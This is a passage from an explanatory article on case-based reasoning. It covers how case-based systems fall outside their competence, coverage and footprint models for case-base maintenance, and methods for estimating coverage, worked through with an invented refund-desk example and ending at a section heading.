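# Estimating When a Case-Based AI System Is Outside Its Competence

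## How case-based systems work and how they come to be out of their depth

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and reusing their solutions. A *case* is a stored problem together with its solution or recorded outcome, the *case base* is the collection of stored cases, and the *query* is the new problem. The method grew out of Roger Schank's theory, published in 1982, of how one situation reminds people of another. Janet Kolodner, working in Schank's group at Yale, built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza regard as the first case-based reasoning program in *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994). CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

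Industry found uses for the idea fairly quickly. At Lockheed, engineers had to choose which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. There was no theory of how to do this and very few general rules, and only a few experienced people knew how. A program that retrieved earlier oven loads, good and bad, went into regular use there in the autumn of 1990.

The method suits jobs like that because nobody has to write the rules down. But without written rules, there is also no written statement of where the system stops being reliable. And a search for the most similar case always finds one unless the collection is empty, though that case may be useless.

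### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a physician examines a patient and retrieves an earlier case by remembering a patient from two weeks before who shared important symptoms (and not, say, hair colour). The physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment, with changes where the patients differ. If the treatment fails, the physician works out why and revises it. The physician then retains the episode for next time, including any failure.

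Errors show up in the revise step, which usually happens outside the program, where somebody has to apply the solution and wait for the result. As Aamodt and Plaza point out, the result of a medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to appear, and in the meantime the new case can stay in the case base, marked as unevaluated. A warning that a problem is beyond the system is therefore most useful before reuse, when the system has only the query and the retrieved cases to judge from.

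Such a warning is useful only if there is another way to handle the problem. When its cases failed to give a correct solution, CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease, ran a slow causal model of the heart and stored the result as a new case. Other systems can pass the problem to a person.

### Similarity and voting

Retrieval needs a similarity measure, a function that scores how alike a query and a case are. López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues describe the common method in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, which is to list the features of a problem, define a similarity for each one, and take a weighted average. The weights come from an expert or from a learning procedure. The program then retrieves either the *k* most similar cases or every case above some threshold. The choice matters here because only a threshold can leave the program with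 no cases.

Many programs measure distance instead, which is the same idea turned upside down. The basic version in Cunningham and Delany's *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) is

d(q, x) = Σ w_f · δ(q_f, x_f)

where q is the query, x is a stored case, the sum runs over the features f, and w_f is the weight of each feature. For a numerical feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, δ is the size of the gap between the two values. For a category it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. A feature that nobody put on the list adds nothing to the sum, however much it matters to the answer.

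When the answer is a category, such as "approve" or "deny", the program can choose it by a vote among the retrieved cases. In k-nearest-neighbour classification, the program finds the *k* closest cases and returns the most frequent answer among them. A common refinement weights each case's vote by 1/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the new case, so that nearer cases count for more.

In an invented example, a shop's refund program stores eight past decisions and compares them by one feature, the number of days since purchase. The shop approved refunds at days 3, 8, 12, 20 and 27, and denied them at days 34, 41 and 90. It accepts returns within 30 days, but the case base doesn't contain this rule. The program decides each new request by a majority vote among the three nearest cases, measuring distance as the difference in days.

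Three customers come in. One bought the goods 65 days ago, another 31 days ago, and the last 21 days ago. By the time the last customer comes in, the shop has cut its limit from 30 days to 14. Each stored decision has a date, but the program does not compare dates.

| Query | Three nearest cases (distance in days) | Vote | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 65 | 41 denied (24), 90 denied (25), 34 denied (31) | Deny, 3 to 0 | Deny |
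| Day 31 | 34 denied (3), 27 approved (4), 41 denied (10) | Deny, 2 to 1 | Deny |
| Day 21, limit now 14 days | 20 approved (1), 27 approved (6), 12 approved (9) | Approve, 3 to 0 | Deny |

The desk gets day 65 right, though its nearest record is more than three weeks away. It also gets day 31 right, but partly by luck. In the weighted vote, denial scores 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43, and approval scores 0.25, so denial has only about 63% of the total. Any cut-off from 27 to 33 days would have produced the same eight records. If the shop's limit had been 32 days, the desk would have wrongly denied the day 31 return.

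Day 21 is the most worrying of the three queries because it has the closest neighbour and a unanimous vote, yet it is the only one the desk gets wrong.

### Adaptation

The refund desk copies an old answer unchanged. Aamodt and Plaza call this a trivial type of reuse, and it is often enough for sorting things into categories. Design and planning need *adaptation*, which means changing a retrieved solution to fit the query, because the exact plan a customer wants is unlikely to be in the case base already.

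López de Mántaras and colleagues illustrate adaptation with CHEF, a program that planned recipes. Asked for a dish with chicken and snow peas, CHEF could retrieve a recipe for beef and broccoli and swap the ingredients, which is called substitution. It might then have to add a step for skinning the chicken, which is called transformation because it changes the structure of the recipe. In a third kind, generative adaptation, a program stores how it arrived at the old solution and replays that method on the new problem.

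All of this takes knowledge that the cases may not contain. Leake (1996) notes in *CBR in Context* that people often choose case-based reasoning because they lack a good theory of the domain, but then need part of that theory to write the adaptation rules. Many developers have given up on automatic adaptation. Their systems retrieve an old case, propose it, and leave the changes to the user.

### The same steps in language-model agents

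The newest systems of this kind use large language models, and they come with three terms of their own.

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes.

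*Retrieval-augmented generation* means searching a collection of documents for passages related to a question and giving them to a language model along with the question. The model then draws on both the passages and what it learned in training.

An *agent with a memory of past episodes* is a language model that works through a task in steps, records what it tried and how that turned out, and is later shown the records of similar tasks. Its memory is in effect a case base.

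*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) defines a case for an LLM agent as a problem, a solution, an outcome and some metadata, such as the time, the conditions and where the record came from. The agent retrieves cases by comparing embeddings, and the language model adapts them. The paper's retrieval formula compares the query only with the problem part of each case, so the time of the episode is recorded but doesn't affect the score, as with the refund desk at day 21.

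*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) adds a case base to an agent that enters data-science competitions. Each case holds a structured description, a snapshot of working code and a record of how well the code did. Over 108 retrievals, the average embedding similarity was 0.882, but a measure of overlap in the code averaged only 0.305. Stocker takes this to mean that the agent borrowed ideas and did not copy code, but adds that only controlled tests could establish it. That reading seems reasonable, but a similarity score of 0.88 evidently doesn't show how much of an old solution will carry over to a new problem.

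### Competence, confidence and accuracy

It is easy to run three different things together when asking whether a system is "good enough" for a problem.

*Competence* is the range of problems a system can solve correctly. It depends on the whole system, so adding cases is only one way to widen it. Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, notes that a system with detailed enough cases may need little adaptation, while one with powerful adaptation may need only a few cases. López de Mántaras and colleagues warn that deleting cases to speed up retrieval may leave a system permanently unable to solve some problems, because it may have no other knowledge from which to rebuild the deleted cases.

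*Confidence* is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be correct. The system has to make this estimate when it answers, using whatever information it has.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers to a set of queries that turned out to be right. It can be measured only afterwards, and it depends on which queries came in. If every customer came back within a week, the refund desk would have a perfect record, but nobody would know whether it handles returns on day 31 correctly.

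The desk answered two of the three queries above correctly. If it used the share of votes as its confidence, it would report 100% for day 65, 67% for day 31 and 100% for day 21, so its one wrong answer, day 21, would tie for the highest score. Day 65 is strictly within the desk's competence, because the answer is right. But the desk has no nearby evidence that it is right, so for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, day 65 is much the same as a query outside the desk's competence.

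### Two regularities

According to Leake (1996), reusing old solutions rests on two assumptions, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problems one meets tend to recur. In *When Experience is Wrong*, Leake and Wilson (1999) turned these assumptions into measurable quantities.

*Problem-solution regularity* is the degree to which similar problems have similar solutions. Leake and Wilson define it using two distances. The first is the distance the program computes between a query and a stored problem. The second, which they call the "real" distance, is how far the stored solution is from what the query needs, by whatever standard the evaluator cares about, such as the time it takes to adapt the solution or the reliability of the adaptation. For each query, they take the case or cases that the program ranks closest and calculate what fraction are also among the best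 available by real distance, within a chosen tolerance. Problem-solution regularity is the average of that fraction over a sequence of queries.

*Problem-distribution regularity* is the degree to which new problems resemble stored ones. Leake and Wilson measure it as the share of queries that have at least one stored case within a chosen distance.

At the refund desk, with a distance limit of five days, days 31 and 21 have a stored case close enough and day 65 does not, so problem-distribution regularity is 2/3. For problem-solution regularity, the real distance is 0 if a stored case's outcome is the correct answer to the query and 1 if it isn't, with no tolerance. The closest case is a good one for days 65 and 31 but a bad one for day 21, so this regularity is also 2/3, though a different customer causes the shortfall.

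Day 31 passes both tests even though its answer was shaky, because Leake and Wilson assume a system that reasons from its single most similar case. Their measure therefore doesn't account for disagreement among the neighbours, which has to be measured separately.

A more serious difference between the two regularities is how easily a system can check them. Checking problem-distribution regularity, or whether queries look like past problems, takes almost no extra computation, because the program already computes the distances in order to retrieve. Checking problem-solution regularity, or whether past cases are still a good guide, requires the real distance, and finding that requires knowing which case would have been the right one to retrieve. Leake and Wilson remark that if a system could work this out with little computation at retrieval time, it could always make perfect retrievals.

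### Four ways to be out of competence

Neither regularity is guaranteed, and even a system that starts with plenty of both can lose them when its users, tasks or surroundings change. This can show up in a single query in four ways.

The simplest cause is that no close case exists. This is a failure of problem-distribution regularity, and day 65 is an example. It falls outside the case base's coverage, which is the set of problems that its cases can be used to solve. A program can detect this from the distance to the nearest case alone, provided someone has set a threshold. Choosing the threshold is harder than it looks, because a gap of 24 days would matter much more to a shop with a 30-day limit than to one with a one-year limit.

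Close cases may also disagree, as they do at day 31. Problem-solution regularity is weak there, meaning that a small change in the problem flips the solution. The split vote is visible whether the query is near a real boundary or the program leaves out a feature that matters. For example, if the shop never took back sale items, two purchases of the same age could have opposite outcomes, and storing more cases described only by their age would not help.

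Close cases can also agree but no longer apply. Leake and Wilson describe two ways this can happen to a program that plans driving routes from old ones. The program may ignore the direction in which someone drove an old route, which does no harm until it has to plan for an area full of one-way streets. Or roads may close, blocking a route that used to work. Wilson also gives the example of someone who fills in this year's tax return by following last year's, although the tax code has changed. A *hidden context change* is a change that alters the right answer but leaves the compared features as they were. Day 21 is an example. The distances are small and the vote is unanimous, so no recalculation from the same feature will reveal the problem. The warning has to come from other information, such as the dates of the decisions, news of the new rule, or a run of complaints that someone tracks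 over time.

Finally, a system may find a good case and be unable to adapt it. Leake and Wilson treat flawed adaptation knowledge as one possible cause of low problem-distribution regularity, because better adaptation would let a system use cases from a wider neighbourhood. The refund desk never has this problem, because it only copies. If it also had to work out how much to pay a customer who returns half of a discounted bundle, it might find a case with the same bundle at the same age and still have no rule for splitting the price. López de Mántaras and colleagues report that Barry Smyth and Mark Keane argued that the most similar case can be impossible to adapt when adaptation knowledge is incomplete. Smyth and Keane proposed assessing how adaptable each case is during retrieval, which significantly reduced adaptation failures in their experiments.

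Some of these failures are obvious because the program finds no applicable rule and stops. Others go unnoticed. In Wilson's version of the CHEF example, adapting a recipe to use duck requires an extra step to remove the fat before cooking. A program without that knowledge could substitute the duck and return a recipe that looks complete and plausible but makes a greasy dish. Language-model agents are more prone to unnoticed failures because a model that does its own adapting will nearly always produce a result, whether or not it has the knowledge the change requires.

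## How a case base's coverage is modelled

A return made 65 days after purchase falls outside the refund desk's coverage because no stored decision is near it. Defining coverage precisely requires a model of which problems each case can solve. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane developed such a model for a different purpose, deciding which cases to delete.

Searching a case base takes longer as it grows. Deleting cases shortens the search, but careless deletion can permanently reduce a system's competence, so Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget* (1995), needed a way to identify which cases the system had to keep.

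### Coverage and reachability

The *coverage* of a case is the set of problems that a system can solve by using it. The *reachability* of a problem is the set of cases that the system can use to solve it. Nobody can list either set in full, because there are too many possible problems and most haven't come up yet.

Smyth and Keane get round this by letting the stored cases stand in for future problems. Every case contains a problem, so one can ask which of the other stored problems it would solve:

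Coverage(c) = {c′ in C : Solves(c, c′)}

Reachability(c) = {c′ in C : Solves(c′, c)}

Here C is the case base, and Solves(c, c′) is true when the system can retrieve c and adapt its solution to the problem in c′. A case solves itself, so it belongs to both of its own sets.

The substitution relies on the *representativeness assumption*, which is that stored cases are a fair sample of future problems. Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, repeat the usual defence that if the cases were unlike future problems, case-based reasoning would be the wrong method anyway. (This is Mark Wilson; David Wilson worked with Leake on the two regularities.) The defence is fair, but it gives a system no way to discover that the assumption is false. Leake and Wilson also warn that the assumption is shaky while a case base is young, since the first cases to arrive may not be typical.

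The refund desk example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose one stored decision solves another if the ages of the two purchases differ by at most 8 days and both decisions had the same outcome.

| Case | Coverage set (days) | Type | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, approved | 3, 8 | Auxiliary | 5/6 |
| Day 8, approved | 3, 8, 12 | Spanning | 7/6 |
| Day 12, approved | 8, 12, 20 | Spanning | 1 |
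| Day 20, approved | 12, 20, 27 | Spanning | 7/6 |
| Day 27, approved | 20, 27 | Auxiliary | 5/6 |
| Day 34, denied | 34, 41 | Support | 1 |
| Day 41, denied | 34, 41 | Support | 1 |
| Day 90, denied | 90 | Pivotal | 1 |

Each reachability set is the same as the coverage set here because both conditions are symmetric, but this isn't true in general. The planning tests in *A Case-Addition Policy for Case-Base Maintenance* (Yang and Zhu, 2001) measure the effort of adapting a plan by the number of steps the program has to add. A long plan that contains a short one can therefore solve the short problem with no added steps, but adapting the short plan to the long problem may require too many.

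### Four types of case

A *pivotal* case is one that no other case can solve. The day 90 case is pivotal because the next nearest decision is 49 days away. If the desk deletes it, the case base no longer covers that problem under the model.

An *auxiliary* case covers only part of what a single neighbouring case covers. For example, the case at day 3 is auxiliary because it covers days 3 and 8, while the case at day 8 covers days 3, 8 and 12. Deleting an auxiliary case may slow the system down, but according to the model it doesn't reduce competence.

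A *spanning* case links regions that other cases cover separately. Day 12 overlaps with day 8 on one side and day 20 on the other, and those two together already cover everything it covers. Day 12 would matter only if one of them were removed.

*Support* cases come in groups, such as days 34 and 41, whose members all have the same coverage. The system can lose any members of a group as long as one is left.

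Smyth and Keane's deletion rule follows from these types. The system deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases (starting with the largest group), then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when nothing else is left. Recomputing the types after every change would be too slow, so the system updates them using rules of thumb. For example, if the system uses a pivotal case to solve a new problem and stores the result, the two cases become a support group.

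They tested the rule on a program that valued houses by finding similar ones. It began with 50 cases and, without learning anything new, solved all 160 test problems. Smyth and Keane then let it store new cases up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete one before it could add another. They ran the 160 problems under four deletion policies:

| Policy | Which case the program deletes | Competence at the end |
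|---|---|---|
| Footprint | The least important by type | 100% |
| Footprint-utility | The least important by type, with usefulness as the tie-breaker | 100% |
| Random | Any case | 86% |
| Utility | The least useful, judged by frequency of use, time saved and the cost of matching | 80% |

Competence under the random and utility policies began to fall almost as soon as the case base was full. Deleting the least useful case did worse than deleting one at random, probably because isolated cases are seldom needed and so score low on usefulness, even though no other case can replace them.

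In a second experiment, Smyth and Keane varied the limit from 5 cases to 95. The case base had 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases, no spanning cases, and 25 support cases in 7 groups. Full coverage therefore required at least 27 cases, including all 20 pivotal cases and one from each support group. With a limit just above 25, the two coverage-aware policies reached about 90% competence and the other two about 60%.

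If 20 of the 50 cases were pivotal, none of the other cases could solve those 20 stored problems. Had the 160 test problems been a similar mix, the program should have failed on a large share of them, but it solved them all. Smyth and Keane may have chosen test problems close to the starting cases, or used a stricter definition of "solves" when sorting the cases than when scoring the answers. The experiment is good evidence that the four types identify the cases a given set of problems depends on, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict how a case base will do on problems that nobody has picked in advance.

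### Groups and footprints

The four types describe individual cases. Smyth and Elizabeth McKenna then modelled the competence of a whole case base, beginning with *Modelling the competence of case-bases* (1998). *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* (Smyth and McKenna, 2000) sets out a version of the model step by step.

Smyth and McKenna first combine each case's coverage set and reachability set into a *related set*. Two cases share coverage if their related sets overlap. A *competence group* is a collection of cases that share coverage, directly or through other members, and share none with any case outside it. The refund desk has three groups. The five approvals form a chain from day 3 to day 27, the denials at days 34 and 41 form a pair, and the day 90 case is a group by itself. They argue that groups are the real units of competence because each contributes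 to competence independently.

Within each group they look for a *footprint*, a minimal set of cases with the same coverage as the whole group. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all the cases in the group and an empty footprint.
2. Add the case with the largest coverage set to the footprint.
3. Remove every case that it covers, including itself, from the group, and update the coverage sets of those that remain.
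4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cases remain.

Among the approvals, days 8, 12 and 20 tie for the largest coverage set, with three cases each. If the desk picks day 8, it covers days 3, 8 and 12, and day 20 covers the remaining approvals. The other two groups contribute day 34 (or 41) and day 90, so the footprint is {8, 20, 34, 90}, half the size of the whole case base.

If the desk picks day 12 first, it removes days 8, 12 and 20 and leaves days 3 and 27, which are too far apart to cover each other. It then has to keep both, and the footprint grows to five cases. The algorithm is greedy: it takes the best next step without looking further ahead, so it can miss the smallest footprint. Yang and Zhu show that finding the best case base of a given size is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. They also prove that a very similar greedy method achieves at least 63%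 of the best possible coverage for that size. With room for two approvals, for instance, a desk that started with day 12 would cover four of the five days, or 80% of the best result.

A footprint may also lose more than the model suggests. Suppose a desk copies the single nearest decision instead of holding a vote. With all eight records and a 30-day limit, it decides correctly for every possible day. With only {8, 20, 34, 90}, it wrongly denies a request at day 28, which is 6 days from a denial and 8 days from an approval. It makes the same mistake at days 29 and 30.

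The model classes day 27 as auxiliary, and so among the first cases to delete, because day 20 is close enough to solve the same problem. But day 27 is also the approval closest to the limit, and without it the desk retrieves a denial. The 8-day rule tests only whether day 20 *could* supply the right answer, not whether the desk would retrieve it. Leake and Wilson's 2011 definition of coverage requires both. That is an improvement, but which case a system retrieves depends on the other cases in the case base, so every deletion can change the coverage of those that remain.

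### Putting a number on coverage

Some cases in a footprint do more than others. Smyth and McKenna measure this with *relative coverage*, which shares out the credit for each problem equally among the cases that can solve it:

RelativeCoverage(c) = Σ 1 / |Reachability(c′)|

The sum runs over every c′ in the coverage set of c, and the vertical bars mean the number of cases in a set. The case at day 8 covers day 3, which two cases can solve, and days 8 and 12, each of which three cases can solve. Its relative coverage is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 7/6. The case at day 12 covers as many cases but scores only 1, because other cases duplicate more of its coverage. If the desk had used relative coverage to break the tie, it would have avoided the larger footprint.

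Smyth and McKenna score a whole case base by adding up the relative coverage of its footprint cases. The total is about 4.33 for the footprint {8, 20, 34, 90} and about 4.67 for the larger footprint {3, 12, 27, 34, 90}, although both cover all of the same case base. The score therefore depends partly on how the program broke a tie.

An alternative formula uses density. The density of a case is its average similarity to the other members of its group, and the density of a group is the average over its members. Leake and Wilson give the coverage of a group G as

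GroupCoverage(G) = 1 + |G| × (1 − GroupDensity(G))

and add up the groups to get the coverage of the case base. A large group scores higher than a small one, but a group of near-identical cases scores lower than a spread-out group of the same size. Ian Watson's lecture slides, *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, give the reasoning, which is that densely packed cases are largely redundant. This holds only if the problem space is regular and uniform. If it isn't, Watson writes, predictions will degrade "(gracefully ?)", and the question mark is his.

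Suppose the desk defines similarity as 1 − (gap in days / 100). The five approvals are 12 days apart on average, so their density is 0.88 and their coverage is 1 + 5 × 0.12, or 1.60. The pair of denials has a density of 0.93 and a coverage of 1.14. The case at day 90 is alone in its group, so the density formula divides zero by zero and a programmer has to choose a value. If the programmer chooses 1, the group's coverage is 1 and the case base's total coverage is 3.74.

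The figure of 3.74 is hard to interpret because it isn't a percentage of problems solved and can rise when nothing has improved. If the desk stored a second copy of each approval, the group would have ten cases and a density of about 0.89, and its coverage would rise from 1.60 to about 2.07, even though the copies solve no new problems. This is probably why Leake and Wilson found that the estimate rose almost linearly as they added cases, regardless of accuracy. The formula may still be useful for comparing case bases of the same size, but a system can't use it to judge whether a particular query is too hard.

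### What counts as solving a problem

All of these quantities depend on the Solves relation, and the model leaves its definition to whoever builds the system.

Smyth and McKenna's own tests in 2000 used 1,400 package holidays and a smaller set of residential properties, and counted a problem as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case exceeded a threshold. Under that definition, a query is covered if the case base contains a similar enough case, so coverage adds no information beyond the similarity score already available at retrieval.

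This did not matter for their question, which was how to update the model with less computation. Normally a program compares each new case with every stored one. Their shortcut compares it with the footprint cases, picks the few most similar, and then checks only the cases related to those. The shortcut was nearly five times faster on the full set of holidays when it selected one footprint case, and it was 100% accurate when it selected five. "Accurate" here means that the shortcut produced the same coverage sets as the slow method. Neither method checked whether a holiday that the program counted as a solution would have suited the customer.

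If the refund desk drops the same-outcome condition and keeps only the 8-day limit, the approval at day 27 "solves" the denial at day 34, because they are 7 days apart. The two groups on either side of the refund limit then merge. Coverage appears continuous from day 3 to day 41, which hides the gap around the refund limit, where the desk most needs to be careful.

Other researchers define "solves" by how much work adaptation takes. Yang and Zhu say a case covers another if turning its solution into the other's takes less work than a fixed limit. This is better than comparing problems because it takes the solutions into account, but somebody still has to set the limit. In *Remembering Why to Remember* (2000), Leake and David Wilson tried different limits in a route planner. A higher limit let them shrink the case base further, but the remaining cases took more work to adapt. The model doesn't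 measure that extra work because it counts every problem within the limit as equally solved.

A yes-or-no answer works especially poorly when solutions can be partly right. In *Navigating Through Case Base Competence*, Grachten, García and Arcos (2005) studied TempoExpress, a program that changes the tempo of recorded saxophone performances while keeping them expressive. They replaced Solves with a score from 0 to 1, the share of notes in a phrase for which a retrieved case supplied an interpretation. The boundaries of competence depended heavily on the score they required of a solution. With a cut-off of 0.9, half of the competence groups had five cases or fewer, while at 0.2 some had more than 400 of the 1,310 cases.

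Grachten and colleagues also drew maps of competence, in which some regions mix high and low competence. In those regions, the program can retrieve quite similar problems that don't provide a good solution. A model that defines "solves" by similarity could not produce such a map. However, Grachten and colleagues describe their own score as a stand-in for the true "solves" relation, because it counts the notes that received an interpretation and doesn't judge how the result sounds.

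Combining several cases, as the refund desk does when it takes a vote, complicates coverage further. *Competence Guided Model for Casebase Maintenance* (Mathew and Chakraborti, 2017) proposes a competence model for solutions built from more than one case. For classification, Lisa Cummins's doctoral thesis on case-base maintenance lists several incompatible definitions and notes that McKenna and Smyth did not describe theirs when they presented one of their deletion algorithms. Under a definition from Sarah Jane Delany and Pádraig Cunningham, a case helps to solve another if it is among the other's nearest neighbours and has the same outcome, and if the vote gives the correct result.

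This definition nearly reverses which of the refund desk's records are pivotal. Each record is removed in turn, and its three nearest neighbours vote on it. Day 90 gets the correct answer because of the denials at days 34 and 41, so it is no longer pivotal. The vote is wrong at days 27, 34 and 41, so those are now the records that no other case can solve. The voting rule therefore places the desk's weak spot around the refund limit, rather than far past it at day 90 as the 8-day rule did. For a shop with a fixed limit, the voting rule is more accurate, because day 90 is an easy denial.

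Any definition of coverage that uses outcomes also becomes circular when a real query arrives, because the desk would need the right answer to tell whether the query is covered. Problem-solution regularity is hard to check for the same reason. The desk can only assume that a case which solved its stored neighbours will also solve the query, and its only evidence is that the query is similar.

### Queries near an isolated case

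Unlike a similarity score, the model records how each case relates to the cases around it. This matters most when the nearest case is isolated.

Smyth and Keane describe pivotal cases as outliers, and say that only the pivotal case can solve problems in its region. The desk has tested its 8-day rule around day 10, where neighbouring records correctly give each other's answers, but not around day 90, where the denial has no neighbours to test it against. The claim that day 90 covers days 82 to 98 is therefore an extrapolation from the rest of the case base. Distance alone doesn't show this difference. A request at day 88 looks about as safe as one at day 10, because the first is 2 days from the denial at day 90 and the second is 2 days from the approvals at days 8 and 12.

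A pivotal neighbour is a reason to be less confident than the distance alone would justify, though the answer may still be right. An answer with many neighbours can also be wrong. For example, the desk got the request at day 21 wrong after the shop cut its limit to 14 days, even though the request has two approvals within 8 days, both from groups of records that support each other perfectly.

Day 90 is pivotal because it is far from every other case, but a recording error can also make a case pivotal. Suppose a clerk had typed "denied" by mistake for a return at day 10. With no other denial within 8 days, that record would be pivotal even though it sits among the approvals. Smyth and Keane's policy would keep the error until every other type of case had been deleted. Cummins notes a related weakness in methods that build a smaller case base by adding whatever cases the current one gets wrong.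 Neighbouring cases misclassify bad records, so these methods tend to keep them.

To tell a rare but sound case from a bad one, a system has to look at the errors a case causes as well as the problems it solves. Delany (2009), in *The Good, the Bad and the Incorrectly Classified*, profiles each case by its coverage, its reachability and two further sets. The *liability set* contains the cases it helps to misclassify, and the *dissimilarity set* contains the cases that help to misclassify it. At a desk that copies its nearest record, the mistaken denial at day 10 would give the wrong answer for day 8 and day 12, so both would be in its liability set. The liability set for the day 90 case would be empty. According to Cummins, Delany consistently improved accuracy by deleting cases that were misclassified and helped to misclassify others.

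Deleting cases to save time can leave a system with hardly any of this information. In the footprint {8, 20, 34, 90}, no two records are within 8 days of each other, so every one is pivotal. The desk didn't need the four deleted records to cover the stored problems, but they were its only means of checking the four it kept. The footprint is also no longer a fair sample of past requests, because deletion thinned out the busy regions and left the quiet ones intact. A system that needs to estimate its own competence would do better to keep the deleted cases somewhere, even if it doesn't search them for every query.

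Adding cases can also mislead a system. Under Smyth and Keane's update rule, a pivotal case stops being pivotal once the system has used it to solve a new problem and stored the result. That makes sense if somebody has confirmed the answer, but otherwise the new case only copies the old one's solution, and the two will agree whether or not they are right. Suppose the desk denies a request at day 83 by copying the case at day 90, stores the denial, and then uses it to deny a request at day 76. Four more requests, each a week younger than the last, would extend the chain to day 48, within reach of the denial at day 41. The model would then show unbroken coverage from day 34 to day 90, including the once-empty region around day 65, even though nobody had checked any of the new answers.

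## Checking coverage estimates and finding gaps before use

A few unchecked denials can make the refund desk's coverage look unbroken from day 34 to day 90, so a high coverage score doesn't guarantee correct answers. To test whether the two tend to go together, a researcher can hold back some problems with known answers, let the system solve them, and compare its accuracy with the score the coverage model gave in advance. Leake and Wilson made this comparison in a 2011 study.

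### Coverage scores against accuracy

The four datasets came from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The tasks were to recognise advertisements among images on web pages (Ads), classify particles from a physics experiment (MiniBOONE), classify people by income (Adult) and judge whether buyers would find a car acceptable (Car). The program answered each problem from its three nearest cases.

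Leake and Wilson split each dataset at random into ten parts. They drew the case base from one part and tested it on the other nine, then repeated this for each part. As the case base grew, they compared its accuracy on the test problems with three kinds of estimate, none of which could use the test problems:

- *Group coverage* is the density formula, added up over the competence groups.
- *Leave-one-out testing* removes a stored case, solves its problem with the remaining cases, and checks the answer against the recorded one. Leake and Wilson ran it on every stored case, and also on a limited sample to save time.
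- *Monte Carlo sampling* invents random problems, here 50 of them spread evenly over the problem space, and reports the share that have a similar enough stored case.

Group coverage kept climbing in nearly a straight line after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop adding cases. Leake and Wilson add that Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2005), in *Complexity-Guided Case Discovery for Case Based Reasoning*, had already seen the same growth.

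The straight line follows from the formula, in which a group G scores 1 + |G| × (1 − density). If new cases come from the same region as the old ones, the average similarity within a group hardly changes, just as the average height difference between two people is about the same in a random sample of 50 as in one of 500. Call the constant density D. Every new case then adds 1 − D to the score, however many cases are already there. If all the groups have the same density, the whole case base scores

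(number of groups) + n × (1 − D)

where n is the number of cases. This is a straight line as long as the number of groups holds steady. The refund desk's approvals have a density of 0.88, so each one adds 0.12. Fifty approvals would score 7 and 500 would score 61, but the desk can't be right more than 100% of the time.

The other two estimates did much better. On Ads and MiniBOONE, both followed real accuracy closely after an initial lag. The estimates differed more on Adult and Car, where full leave-one-out testing was closest to real accuracy and Monte Carlo sampling was furthest from it.

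### How many cases are enough?

Leake and Wilson then used the estimates to predict how many cases a system would need. They fitted each set of estimates to the curve

f(x) = c · (1 − (x + b)^−p)

where x is the number of cases, c is the level at which the curve flattens out, and b and p set its shape. The method makes no prediction until the curve has passed its "elbow", where the gains begin to shrink. The target was to come within 5% of the accuracy that the largest case base in the experiment reached. After 120 cases, the errors were as follows, as a percentage of that largest case base's size:

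| Dataset | Limited leave-one-out | Full leave-one-out | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | No prediction | 19% | 15% |
| MiniBOONE | No prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Adult | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Car | 1038% | 15% | 18% |

Monte Carlo sampling beat full leave-one-out testing on three of the four datasets, and it was also faster except on very small case bases. The table covers only one point in the experiment, though, and Monte Carlo had the higher average error on this task over the whole experiment. Its advantage was that it could often make a prediction when leave-one-out testing gave no usable curve. The experiment also made the task easier for all the methods, because the target was based on the accuracy that the case base eventually reached. A developer who has only 120 cases so far doesn't know that figure and has to choose a target that may be out of reach.

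### What "covered" means in a random sample

Leave-one-out testing relies on the representativeness assumption because it treats stored cases as stand-ins for future problems. Monte Carlo sampling doesn't need that assumption and can test parts of the problem space where no case has ever come up. Since it never looks up a correct answer, it can test as many points as computing time allows.

One drawback of the sampling method is that it judges coverage from similarity alone. In Leake and Wilson's experiments, a random problem counted as solved if its similarity to the nearest case was above a threshold, and they left how to choose that threshold to future work. Sampling evenly also assumes that future problems will be evenly spread. Where most combinations of features never occur, this is probably a worse assumption than that the stored cases are representative of future problems. Leake and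 Wilson suggest sampling more heavily where problems are likely and giving more weight to serious failures, but they tested neither.

The refund desk shows how far these estimates can be from the truth. Suppose a request counts as covered if its purchase age is within 8 days of that of any stored decision. Of the purchase ages from 1 to 100 days, 66 are covered, so Monte Carlo sampling would give an estimate of about 66%. With only 50 samples, the estimate would typically differ from this by about 7 points by chance. In leave-one-out testing, the system gets five of the eight records right.

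| | Limit of 30 days | Limit cut to 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy over days 1 to 100 | 100% | 84% |
| Leave-one-out estimate | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 66% | 66% |

Under the old limit, the desk's vote gives the right answer on all 100 days, so both estimates are much too low. The leave-one-out estimate is low because losing one record in eight has a large effect near the limit. The Monte Carlo estimate is low because a coverage limit of 8 days is too strict for the long run of easy denials after day 49. Raising the coverage limit to 24 days would lift the Monte Carlo estimate to 100% without changing any of the desk's answers.

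When the shop cuts its limit to 14 days, accuracy falls but neither estimate changes. The desk now wrongly approves requests from day 15 to day 30, although all 16 of those days count as covered, and it is right on all 34 days that count as uncovered.

### Measuring how mixed the neighbours are

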